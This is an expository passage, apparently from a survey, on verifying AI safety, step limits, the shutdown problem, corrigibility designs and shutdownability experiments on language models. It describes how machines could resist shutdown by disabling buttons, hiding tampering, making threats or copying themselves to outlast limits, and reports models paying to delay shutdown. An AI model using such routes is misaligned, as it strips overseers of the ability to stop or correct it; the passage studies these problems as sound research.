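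Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody sets out to write one. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6 per cent of them broke the rule. Watching only the first 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but watching 128 steps missed none. We can infer little from these figures about a capable machine that has information about how its checker works, since it could write a program that first breaks the rule at step 129.

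### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues argue that, because of Rice's theorem, designers should build systems from parts proven to have the desired property instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems after building them. If every part has the property, and every permitted way of joining parts preserves it, then every system built this way has it too.

A layer of a typical neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, so it always halts. A network with a finite number of layers therefore halts too. A language model performs one such calculation for each token, or fragment of a word, that it writes.

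The guarantee can disappear when designers put the network in a loop. A language model keeps writing until it produces a token that marks the end of the text, and it might never produce one, so developers impose a maximum length. An agent adds an outer loop, in which the model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, points out that the outer loop needs its own guarantee. It suggests a counter that covers the whole execution, or a design that always reaches a final state which no input can make it leave.

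People can in principle check a machine that always halts by trying every input, but in practice there are far too many inputs. A prompt of 100 characters, stored in 8 bits each, has 2<sup>800</sup> possible values. Melo and colleagues give 2<sup>80</sup> as an example of a tractable limit. A computer checking a billion inputs a second would take about 38 million years to check 2<sup>80</sup> of them, and a million such computers would take about 38 years.

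Melo and colleagues therefore propose that a separate program, the judge, check each output before it leaves the machine. If the judge rejects an output, the machine returns a harmless standard answer instead. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, provided that the machine and the judge both halt.

The filter is useful when people can state exactly what they want. For example, it can ensure that a number meant to be a probability lies between 0 and 1. For the town short of water, the judge would have to recognise that plan J does serious harm, which the water score does not measure. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

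Building from proven parts has a similar weakness. Two programs that always halt will still halt if one runs after the other, but two programs that are harmless separately may do harm together, as the two models did in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. Melo and colleagues say that a guarantee of halting does not make a machine do what people want. It makes the question of whether the machine does so answerable in principle, which is much less than the title of their 2025 paper suggests.

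### What a step limit achieves

A step limit is the simplest way to guarantee that a search terminates. It would stop even universal search, but the operator would not learn whether no solution exists or the limit was too low. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) work out what else a limit can guarantee. Their paper is a preprint, but they have published versions of its three main theorems written for a proof-checking program.

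Moser and colleagues consider an AI system that proposes new versions of itself, and an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each one. They first prove that, without limits, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. The proof uses a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it.

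They then introduce three limits. Each program may run for at most *T* steps during its test, the search considers at most *B* proposals, and generating a proposal may take at most *G* steps. A program passes the test if it produces the right output within *T* steps. The search works as follows:

1. Run the current version for up to *T* steps and record whether it passes.
2. Generate the next proposal, and skip it if this takes more than *G* steps.
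3. Run the proposal for up to *T* steps. If it passes and the current version did not, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise go back to step 2, and give up after *B* proposals.

Apart from the overhead of running one program inside another, this takes at most

*T* + *B* × (*G* + *T*)

steps. If *T* and *G* are both a million and *B* is 100, the search ends within 201 million steps. Moser and colleagues prove that any version it returns really does better on the test. If the search can generate all *B* proposals in time and at least one of them is an improvement on the test, it will return an improvement.

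The limits also rule out the candidate that does the opposite of what the gate decides. The candidate would have to run the whole search inside itself to compute the decision. The search takes more than *T* steps, so the candidate would exceed its time limit and fail the test.

However, the guarantee covers only what happens within *T* steps. Moser and colleagues show how a series of accepted updates can make a system steadily worse. Suppose the original version solves ten tasks but takes slightly longer than the limit on each. Every update makes the system fast at one more task but unable to do another.

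| Updates accepted | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved too late | Tasks failed | Score on the test | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because the test score keeps rising, while the number of tasks the system can do falls by half. No part of the system is trying to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the test from time to time with a larger limit, which would reveal the loss. A limited test can also miss harm. If it stops after a million steps, it cannot detect that the program would switch on a pump at step 1,000,001.

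### Why finite hardware helps only in principle

Turing's theorem assumes a machine with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> states. If it runs for 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps without halting, it must have returned to an earlier state. As long as it receives no new input and makes no random choices, it will then repeat the same steps forever. So an observer can decide whether a program halts by running it for 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps.

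A machine with 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 37 characters of text, has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states. A computer performing 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second would take about 6 × 10<sup>64</sup> years to go through them all. An ordinary laptop has more than 10<sup>11</sup> bits of memory.

Many programs don't require such a long wait. Anyone can see from the code that a program that counts from one to 2<sup>300</sup> will halt. But Pérez-Acle proves that no shortcut works for every program. Suppose a checker must predict whether a program will open the safe within *T* steps. A hostile program can run the checker on its own code, then open the safe only if the checker predicts that it won't. If the checker finishes well before step *T*, the program still has time to make the prediction wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly *T* steps on some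 programs, about as long as running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage.

Pérez-Acle demonstrated this with eight checkers and limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker ran each program for the full limit, while the others took shortcuts such as running it for half the limit or searching its text for the forbidden instruction. Only the checker that used the full limit was right about the program written to defeat it, and the others were wrong at every limit.

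*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint, responds directly to Melo and colleagues. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite machine by exhaustive search, but argues that in the worst case this takes an impractical amount of computation. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite machines. This claim relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can determine, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita thinks this matters because a self-modifying machine might move from one finite configuration to another.

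CSER's reply applies here too. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a single method that works for every statement, but a particular statement can still have a proof that covers machines of every size. Mathematicians can prove, for example, that a sorting program works on lists of any length. An operator may also need a guarantee only for his own computer. The argument from Trakhtenbrot's theorem has more force if the machine can add hardware or move to other computers, because then nobody knows in advance which configuration to check.

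Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe machine will still be safe after it next modifies itself, and concludes that only a machine that has stopped changing what it does can be permanently certified as safe. The paper allows an exception when designers restrict the machine to a fixed set of changes, though this somewhat limits its ability to improve. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question that no general theorem can settle.

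### Halting after the harm is done

Even a perfect solution to the halting problem would not show whether a machine is safe. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, the harmful routine takes a finite time, so the program HaltHarm halts exactly when it harms people and otherwise runs forever. Proving that HaltHarm halts would therefore also prove that it harms people.

Step limits have the same weakness when a program acts on the world. Suppose the town's machine has a limit of one million steps, and one of its plans opens a sluice gate at step 900,000 and closes it at step 1,100,000. The machine halts at the limit and leaves the gate open. A limit that could stop a program halfway through an action is safe only if the designers have arranged for something else to finish or undo the action.

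A process can also start other processes. Before it reaches its limit, it might schedule a job on another computer, hire a contractor or copy itself to a rented server. The counter that Melo and colleagues propose would stop only the original program unless designers had extended it to cover the others. In their earlier paper, they also suggest a penalty for running past the deadline, larger than any reward the machine could earn. A machine could avoid that penalty by halting on time and leaving a copy to continue the work.

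To stop the work as well as the process, operators need a record of everything the process has started and control over every computer involved. Restricting permissions can make this easier, because a process that cannot create accounts, spend money or schedule jobs leaves fewer ways for its work to continue after it halts. Even then, halting the process does not undo what it has already done.

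## Designing a machine that accepts being stopped

A step limit stops a machine at a point someone chose in advance, but people may also need to stop it unexpectedly because they have only just noticed what it is doing. If the machine's plans can affect its own off switch, the highest-scoring plan may be one that disables the switch. Researchers have proposed several designs to remove that incentive.

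### The shutdown problem

Soares, Yudkowsky, Armstrong and Benja Fallenstein set out the problem in 2015. They called a machine corrigible if it tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and stays correctable as it develops. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, concentrates on the narrower task of designing an agent that

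1. shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button,
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

A machine that does nothing would meet the first two requirements. Thornley adds the third because developers might otherwise build useful machines that can't be shut down.

Some useful machines already meet all three. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero almost certainly has no information about being shut down and no means of preventing it. The difficulty begins with a machine that has both, such as one that could copy itself to another server or talk its operator out of pressing the button.

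### Why a preference about shutdown is enough

Thornley writes of what an agent "prefers", but this need not imply feelings. It describes which option the agent reliably chooses.

In Thornley's model, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Suppose these actions make the chance of shutdown 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. The table shows the average value of each action to two agents, one that values running on at 10 and shutting down at 4, and another with these values reversed.

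| Action | Chance of shutdown | Running on worth 10, shutdown 4 | Running on worth 4, shutdown 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| Leave alone | 0.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 4.6 | 9.4 |

Both agents interfere with the button. Thornley's first theorem shows that this does not depend on the particular numbers, or even on the agent assigning numerical values to outcomes. An agent that prefers the outcome in which it keeps running will reliably try to prevent shutdown, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it.

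The theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions. The agent looks at least one step ahead. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Its ranking of two options does not depend on what else is available. It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it ranks higher. It is indifferent to moving probability between outcomes it ranks equally. It cares about tampering with the button only because of the results.

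The last condition is the obvious one to break, by training the agent to avoid tampering. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable. Developers could penalise an agent for blocking someone's path to the button, but the agent could also hide its behaviour, make threats, build a decoy button or get another machine to do the blocking. Nobody can currently tell whether training has produced a general aversion to tampering or only an aversion to the methods that came up in training. Even a general aversion might be too weak when tampering would bring an unusually large gain.

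An agent could also escape the theorem by ranking running on and shutting down exactly equal, but Thornley's other theorems show that this can rarely happen if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two options or ranks them exactly equal. Suppose an agent with complete preferences collects facts, and could find between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. Among runs of the same length, it prefers those with more facts. If it ranks a short run with three facts equal to a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that same long run. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run.

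Making an agent give something up to tamper with its shutdown helps less than it might seem. An agent patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts at the next step will also, under modest assumptions, give up 50 facts now to avoid a shutdown that would keep it from getting the 101. In general, a more patient agent will give up more to avoid shutdown, and an agent with no patience is of little use.

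### Compensating the machine for shutdown

Armstrong proposed in 2010 to make the machine indifferent to shutdown by raising the value it assigns to shutting down. If continuing to run is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4, the designers add 6 to the value of shutting down, so that preventing, allowing and causing shutdown are all worth 10. In this approach, called utility indifference, the added amount is adjusted whenever the machine's prospects change.

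*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the timing of the compensating reward matters. Suppose the designers calculate it at the point where someone can press the button. Before reaching that point, the machine can compare going there with going around it. If the detour would slightly reduce its reward, the machine takes the normal route and accepts shutdown. But if it could gain a little by using the button's hardware for something else, the detour might be worth 10.01 instead of 10, and the machine would take it.

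Designers could instead make the reward for shutting down equal to what the machine would get by avoiding shutdown. The machine would then be indifferent between the two and have no reason to choose either. Telling it to obey the human whenever two options tie would help little, because every choice that affects the chance of shutdown would be a tie. The machine would have to defer in all of them, which defeats the purpose of letting it act on its own. A large fixed reward would be worse, since even a machine that was working properly would shut itself down to get it.

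Indifference also gives the machine no reason to keep the button working. If a wire came loose, any repair that used time or resources would lower the machine's score. Nor does the machine have a reason to put a button in any new machine it builds. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem.

### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

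Laurent Orseau and Armstrong warned in 2016 that a machine that learns from experience might learn to avoid interruptions by disabling the button, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes. They looked for learning methods in which repeated interruptions would not change what the machine eventually learns, a property they called safe interruptibility.

Two standard methods differ in this respect. Both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward *r* just received and the estimated value of the next situation *s*′, multiplied by a discount γ for delay:

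Q-learning target: *r* + γ × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *b*) over all actions *b*

Sarsa target: *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the machine actually takes next.

An interruption changes what the machine does next, so it changes the Sarsa target but not the Q-learning target. Suppose a robot can fetch water from a distant tank, worth 10, or a nearby one, worth 8. On half its trips to the distant tank, the operator stops it at a gate and sends it home, which is worth 2. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning assigns a value of 10 to reaching the gate, because the best action there is still to go on. The Sarsa value is 6, the average of 10 and 2. The Sarsa robot therefore switches to the nearby tank, although the operator wanted only to stop particular trips. If it could also disable the stop button, it could learn to do that in the same way.

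Orseau and Armstrong modified Sarsa so that *a*′ is the action the robot would have taken without the interruption. The estimate for the gate then rises towards 10. Their result also requires limits on how often people interrupt, because a robot that never gets past the gate can't learn what is beyond it.

*The Veto Variable* points out that the guarantee holds only for certain algorithms and only in the limit of long learning. The guarantee also covers only what a machine learns from interruptions. A language model can read about off switches in its training data and work out the consequences without ever having been interrupted. Even a successfully trained robot behaves as though it will never be interrupted, so it has no more reason to protect the button than any other object in its path.

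### The off-switch game

Utility indifference and safe interruptibility are meant to keep shutdown from affecting the machine's choices. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, instead give the machine a reason to value the switch. Their robot aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

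Suppose a plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Only the human knows which. The average value of acting at once is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a perfect overseer allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The robot gains 6 by leaving the decision to the human, because she prevents the harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this aim never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide, and gains whenever it thinks the plan could turn out well or badly. The same argument shows that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

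Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. She then lets good plans through with probability 1 − *e* and bad plans with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

This exceeds 1 only when *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46. Waiting is still worthwhile if the overseer is wrong three times in ten, because it yields 3.1, but not if the overseer decides by tossing a coin, because it then yields only 0.5.

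The robot's confidence matters as much as the overseer's skill. If the plan were good with probability 0.99, acting at once would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9 − 10.1*e*. The robot would then wait only for an overseer who was wrong less than about 2 per cent of the time. If it were completely certain that the plan was good, any chance of error would make it bypass her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from waiting is

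σ² × *R* − |μ| × *C*.

*R* is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow a plan as its value rises, and *C* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the switch were triggered at random. The robot waits when its uncertainty and her judgement together outweigh that loss. A later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extends the calculation to beliefs and human errors of any form.

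A robot is sometimes right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But in their model, the robot judges how reliable its overseer is, and if it underestimates an adult's reliability, it will ignore the adult's attempt to stop it too.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their simulated robot more uncertain than its evidence justified, it became more inclined to wait for the human's decision but produced less value. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another way to learn what the human wanted, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide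 for itself.

### A machine that is wrong about its aim

The off-switch game assumes that the robot is already trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) notes that building such a robot is a difficult open problem. Carey shows how a single programming error can remove the robot's incentive to obey.

In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value is correct, and her instructions reveal it. But one machine in ten has a plus sign where its programmers meant a minus, so it calculates the value of the risky action as either 2 or 54. Both are more than the 1 it would get from the safe action and the 0 from shutting down, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, even though it interprets her instructions correctly.

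In 5 per cent of all cases, the faulty machine causes the loss of 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No other case yields more than 2, so the human is better off not using the machine at all. If obedience to the button is hard-coded, however, she can order the safe action, shut down any machine that disobeys, and earn 0.9 on average. This works even if the machine's goal is completely wrong, as long as the small piece of code connecting the button is correct. But if the faulty machine can find a way around the button, it will use it, and the expected loss returns.

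People want an off switch mainly for machines whose designers have made a mistake, so this is a serious objection. The theorem about the off-switch game is still useful when a machine has roughly the right aim but is uncertain about the details. It offers little protection against a wrong aim unless there is also an independent switch.

The philosopher Sven Neth added two objections in 2025. First, an agent might not value learning what people want. Free information never hurts an agent that maximises expected value, but some agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes can reasonably refuse it. Second, an agent that does value learning might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences from how they use the switch.

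*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even a machine with the right aim to resist shutdown. Suppose the machine running the town's pumps detects a crack in the main pipe and starts to close a valve. The operator sees only that the hospital is about to lose its water, so she moves to shut the machine down. If the machine can't show her the sensor readings in time, it has good reason to expect her to make the wrong decision. As machines become more capable, they may more often have information that their overseers lack or can't interpret.

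### No preference between short and long runs

Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. A person choosing between two very different careers may have no preference between them, and still have none if one offers an extra £10 a year. This differs from ranking the careers exactly equal, because the person would then prefer the one with the extra £10.

Thornley applies this to trajectories, each of which is the whole sequence of events from an agent's start to its shutdown. The agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. The fact collector, for example, prefers five facts to four when both runs are short or both are long, but has no preference between any short run and any long one. The argument that it must have a preference in 30 of the 36 pairs no longer applies.

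If such an agent can choose when to shut down, it picks a running time at random and then does as well as it can in that time. Thornley argues that when the running time is uncertain, the agent will not sacrifice performance to change the odds. Suppose an agent has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, after which its work would score 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, after which it would score 9. It could put effort into staying switched on and cut the chance of an early shutdown to 25 per cent, but its work would then score only 1 or 7. An ordinary maximiser makes the effort, because its average score rises from 5.1 to 5.5. Thornley's agent does not, because it compares the plans separately for each running time, and the effort lowers its score from 3 to 1 in the early case and from 9 to 7 in the late one.

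Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward for training agents of this kind. The agent repeats the same task many times, and on attempt *i* it receives

λ<sup>*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*.

Here *c* is the agent's score, *m* is the best possible score for the length it chose, *k* is the number of lengths available, *n* is how often it has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the short run three times and the long run once, then on the fifth attempt it can earn at most 0.9 for a short run and about 1.11 for a long one. The reward is higher for the length the agent has chosen less often. Every attempt looks the same to the agent, so it does best by choosing at random. Because the formula divides the score by *m*, a long run doesn't earn more just because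 more work is possible in it.

The 2024 experiments used very simple agents that collected coins on a grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural-network agents on unfamiliar grids and to language models. They later found that their language-model results depended partly on the order in which they had listed the options. They reran those experiments with larger models and published the corrected figures on 7 October 2026.

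On the grids, the new agents chose between short and long runs fairly evenly, while agents with an ordinary reward always chose the same length in a given grid. According to the corrected summary, *Towards shutdownable agents*, the new agents also collected 11 or 17 per cent more of the coins available for the chosen length, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues did not expect this, and suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from relying too heavily on details of the training grids.

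For the language models, Cullen and colleagues wrote 2,048 prompts offering choices such as a stronger or weaker report after 50,000 or 100,000 time steps. They measured how randomly a model chose between the two lengths of time, from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for an even split. With only eight answers per prompt, a model equally likely to choose either length would score about 0.90 on average. After the new training, four models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training. They almost always chose the stronger report.

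The harder test used prompts like the one with the scores of 3 and 9, in which a model could pay to make a late shutdown more likely. None of the training prompts involved probabilities. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each model paid, on the main test and on a follow-up test where paying raised the average score only slightly.

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, new training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, new training |
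|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

The new training made every model less likely to accept worse work in order to influence when it was shut down, but on the main test all four still did so about two-thirds of the time or more. Erratic answers alone would move the rate towards 50 per cent, so they can't explain why two of the models fell below 50 per cent on the follow-up test, although one did so only narrowly. The models also still took the action at least 94 per cent of the time when it improved their work at one or both lengths and worsened it at neither. The training therefore seems to teach something about shutdown, but these models are far from the agents in Thornley's theory, which would never accept worse work for that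 purpose. The models were answering written questions about an imagined shutdown, and nobody has yet shown that the effect carries over to agents doing real work.

Hudson objects that an agent that compares plans separately for each length can treat a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed, so it can lose performance and still fall short of corrigibility. Having no preference about length also doesn't prevent an agent from building other agents. A reply in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes this, but argues that exact copies would share the original's lack of preference, and that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing from people who might shut it down.

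### Obedience first, or shutdown as the goal

Another way to protect the shutdown button is to rank obedience above everything else. A machine penalized 1,000 points for evading shutdown would still evade it to gain 1,001. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, quoted in *The Law of Stop*, conclude that the penalty should be infinitely larger than any gain from the task. Aran Nayebi's 2025 design similarly compares plans on safety first and considers the task only to break ties. According to *The Oversight Game*, this design provably meets the criteria for corrigibility without requiring the machine to be uncertain about what people want.

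Giving obedience absolute priority can cause the same problem that kept Soares's broom checking its cauldron. If some precaution raises the probability of obeying from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, a machine that always ranks obedience first has to take that precaution, even if it then never gets any work done. Designers would need to define obedience so that the machine can satisfy it completely, or have the machine treat very small differences in probability as ties. They would also need a way to train this ranking into a neural network, the same difficulty Thornley raised about aversions to tampering.

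Hudson proposes changing how the machine evaluates its plans, so that it acts as if it could reject a shutdown request without penalty, yet accepts the request when it comes. A machine that expects to be able to refuse this way gains nothing by blocking the button beforehand. The method doesn't require ranking obedience against the task and, unlike the off-switch game, can start from any goal.

In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed making shutdown the machine's final goal. People would agree to shut the machine down once it had done some useful work, which would give it a reason to do the work. If it escaped their control, it would presumably switch itself off instead of trying to take over. But Thornley's first theorem also applies to this design, because a machine that prefers shutdown will try to cause it. The town's machine might find that threatening to poison the reservoir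 gets it unplugged sooner than filling the reservoir does. The design therefore depends on people making useful work the easiest way for the machine to get shut down.

### Whether the theorems support fears of catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts Thornley's proof but doubts that it has much bearing on catastrophe. Thorstad argues that the theorem applies to what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, whereas people facing a catastrophe would ask it to stop and explain why. A request can change a preference, as when a dog that has picked up something disgusting prefers to eat it until its owner tells it to drop it.

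For instance, a machine might estimate that continuing to run is worth +10 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 with probability 0.001. The average is 8.99, so the machine prefers running to shutting down, which is worth 0. An urgent request from its operators might raise the probability of disaster to 0.05. Continuing to run would then be worth −40.5 on average, so the machine would prefer to shut down. Thorstad adds that an agent with any respect for human preferences would also care whether it had defied a request, and so would not meet Thornley's condition that tampering makes no difference in itself.

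This reply works for a machine whose goal counts the disaster as a loss. If Carey's sign error made the disaster worth +1,000, the same request would make continuing to run more valuable, at 59.5. If the goal left out the disaster entirely, as the town's water score leaves out the harm from plan J, the request would give the machine no reason to stop. Thorstad recognises that defenders of the theorems could assume such machines, but says they must state and defend that assumption. He argues that machines that don't always do what people want are common, but that they are very different from a machine that would cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically warned it not to.

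Thorstad also criticises a theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023). The theorem concerns an agent in a situation it never met in training, where one action shuts it down and others lead to states that it can keep revisiting. For any goal that fits the training and makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the values of shutdown and one of the revisitable states produces another goal that fits the training equally well. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, shutdown is no longer the best choice under the new goal. With nine revisitable states, there are nine such goals for every one that favours shutdown. If training is equally likely to produce each of these goals, the agent accepts shutdown at most one time in ten.

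Thorstad rejects the assumption that these goals are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal will not steal an unattended albino snake, even if she has never seen one. Language models likewise apply general concepts such as theft to new cases. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show which concept of shutdown a model has learned. Thornley worried that training might teach a list of forbidden tricks instead of a general rule.

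Whether a machine accepts being stopped may depend on what training tends to reinforce. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that a roughly corrigible machine will help people correct its remaining faults and so become more corrigible over time. Others expect training to produce machines that protect whatever goals they already have. *The Veto Variable* reports that no result yet decides between these views. Shutdown experiments bear on the question, though Thorstad considers them too limited to support predictions of catastrophe.

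Thorstad also objects that length-neutral agents lose performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button that extends the run and collect 100. An ordinary agent always presses the button, while a length-neutral one presses it half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average. Cullen and colleagues would score both as fully useful, because they compare each run only with the best run of the same length. The loss grows without limit as the number of coins in the longer run increases.

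Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They reply that an agent that always chose the longer run would have the kind of preference that could lead it to resist shutdown. Thornley has argued that length-neutral agents can still be useful in practice, where they can't be certain how long they will run, but Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this. The loss in Thorstad's example also arises only because the agent controls the length of the run. If the operator sets the length, she can choose the long run, and the length-neutral agent will collect all 100 coins.

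## Limiting solutions to those all affected parties accept

An off switch lets people stop a plan they object to, but they may notice the harm only after the machine has begun. Designers can also exclude objectionable plans before the machine picks one, either by writing the exclusions themselves or by giving a veto to everyone a plan would affect.

### Limits that designers write

A software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent could do so by deleting irreplaceable files. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, used this example to argue that an agent should sometimes refuse an order. Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot must not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They proposed two kinds of constraint for a planner, the program that works out an agent's actions in advance.

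A "don't disturb" constraint forbids any action that makes a given condition false. For the disk, the condition could be that every file is either still on the disk or backed up on tape. If the condition holds for a file at the start, it must still hold for that file after every step of the plan. The agent is not responsible for files lost before it started. Designers can add as many of these constraints as they like without contradiction, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

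A weaker "restore" constraint lets the condition fail during the work, but the agent must make it true again by the end. For example, an agent that unpacks compressed files to search them should compress them again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni ranked "don't disturb" constraints above the user's goal, and the goal above "restore" constraints. The agent therefore refuses to free disk space if the only way is to delete valuable files, but it will leave a file uncompressed if it can't do its job otherwise.

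The planner tests each action before adding it to the plan. When an action threatens a "don't disturb" constraint, the planner has four options:

- Disavow the threat, if the effect in question was already true at the start.
- Confront it, if the action does damage only under some condition, by keeping that condition false.
- Evade it by adding a step that makes the effect harmless, such as copying a file to tape before deleting it.
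- Refuse the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

These tests are quick, and the planner is a satisficer, so it accepts any plan that passes them and achieves the goal.

Their planner needs complete and correct information about the starting situation, and it assumes that nothing else changes the world and that every action has a predictable effect. A town's water system meets none of these conditions. Weld and Etzioni offered their constraints as an illustration and listed problems they had not solved. Some goals legitimately use things up, as making an omelette uses eggs, and a simple ban doesn't define how many are too many. An agent that also tried to prevent people from harming themselves might annoy its users or spend all its time looking for dangers.

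Designers also have to think of each condition. In the town short of water, they could protect the hospital's supply with a "don't disturb" constraint, but they might have forgotten the harm that plan J would cause. The people who would suffer that harm are more likely to notice it.

### A veto for each party

The farmers, the householders and the factory each accept six of the town's ten plans. Only A, C and F are accepted by all three, so the best permitted plan is F, which scores 60. The veto rules out J even though the score doesn't measure J's harm. The veto also rules out six harmless plans, including I, which scores 90.

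If a village downstream joins the negotiation and accepts only plans A to D, the permitted plans shrink to A and C, and the best is C, at 30. Adding a party cannot enlarge the set of permitted plans. If each party independently accepted 60 per cent of plans, ten parties would all accept about one plan in 165, and twenty would all accept about one in 27,000. A machine that can generate many plans may therefore help find the rare ones that everyone accepts.

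A party has reason to accept a plan that leaves it no worse off than it would be if no plan were accepted. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Acceptance is only a rough guide to whether a plan is a Pareto improvement, because people may accept a plan that harms them if they misunderstand it, or refuse one that helps them if they hope for a better offer.

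### When there is much more to share

The veto is of little use if every plan that helps one party hurts another. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) argued that this problem would shrink if AI services greatly increased what the world can produce. He considered two parties who share a fixed stock of resources, and compared 50 per cent growth with thousandfold growth.

Drexler assumed that utility, or how well off a party is, rises roughly with the logarithm of its resources. With base-10 logarithms, every tenfold increase in resources adds one point. In the table, each party starts with 0.5 units and gains or loses points depending on its share of the new total.

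| New total | 90% share | Equal share | 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +0.43 | +0.18 | −0.52 |
| 1,000 | +3.26 | +3.00 | +2.30 |

If the total grows to 1.5, a party that takes 90 per cent leaves the other worse off than before. If it grows to 1,000, even the party with 10 per cent is far better off.

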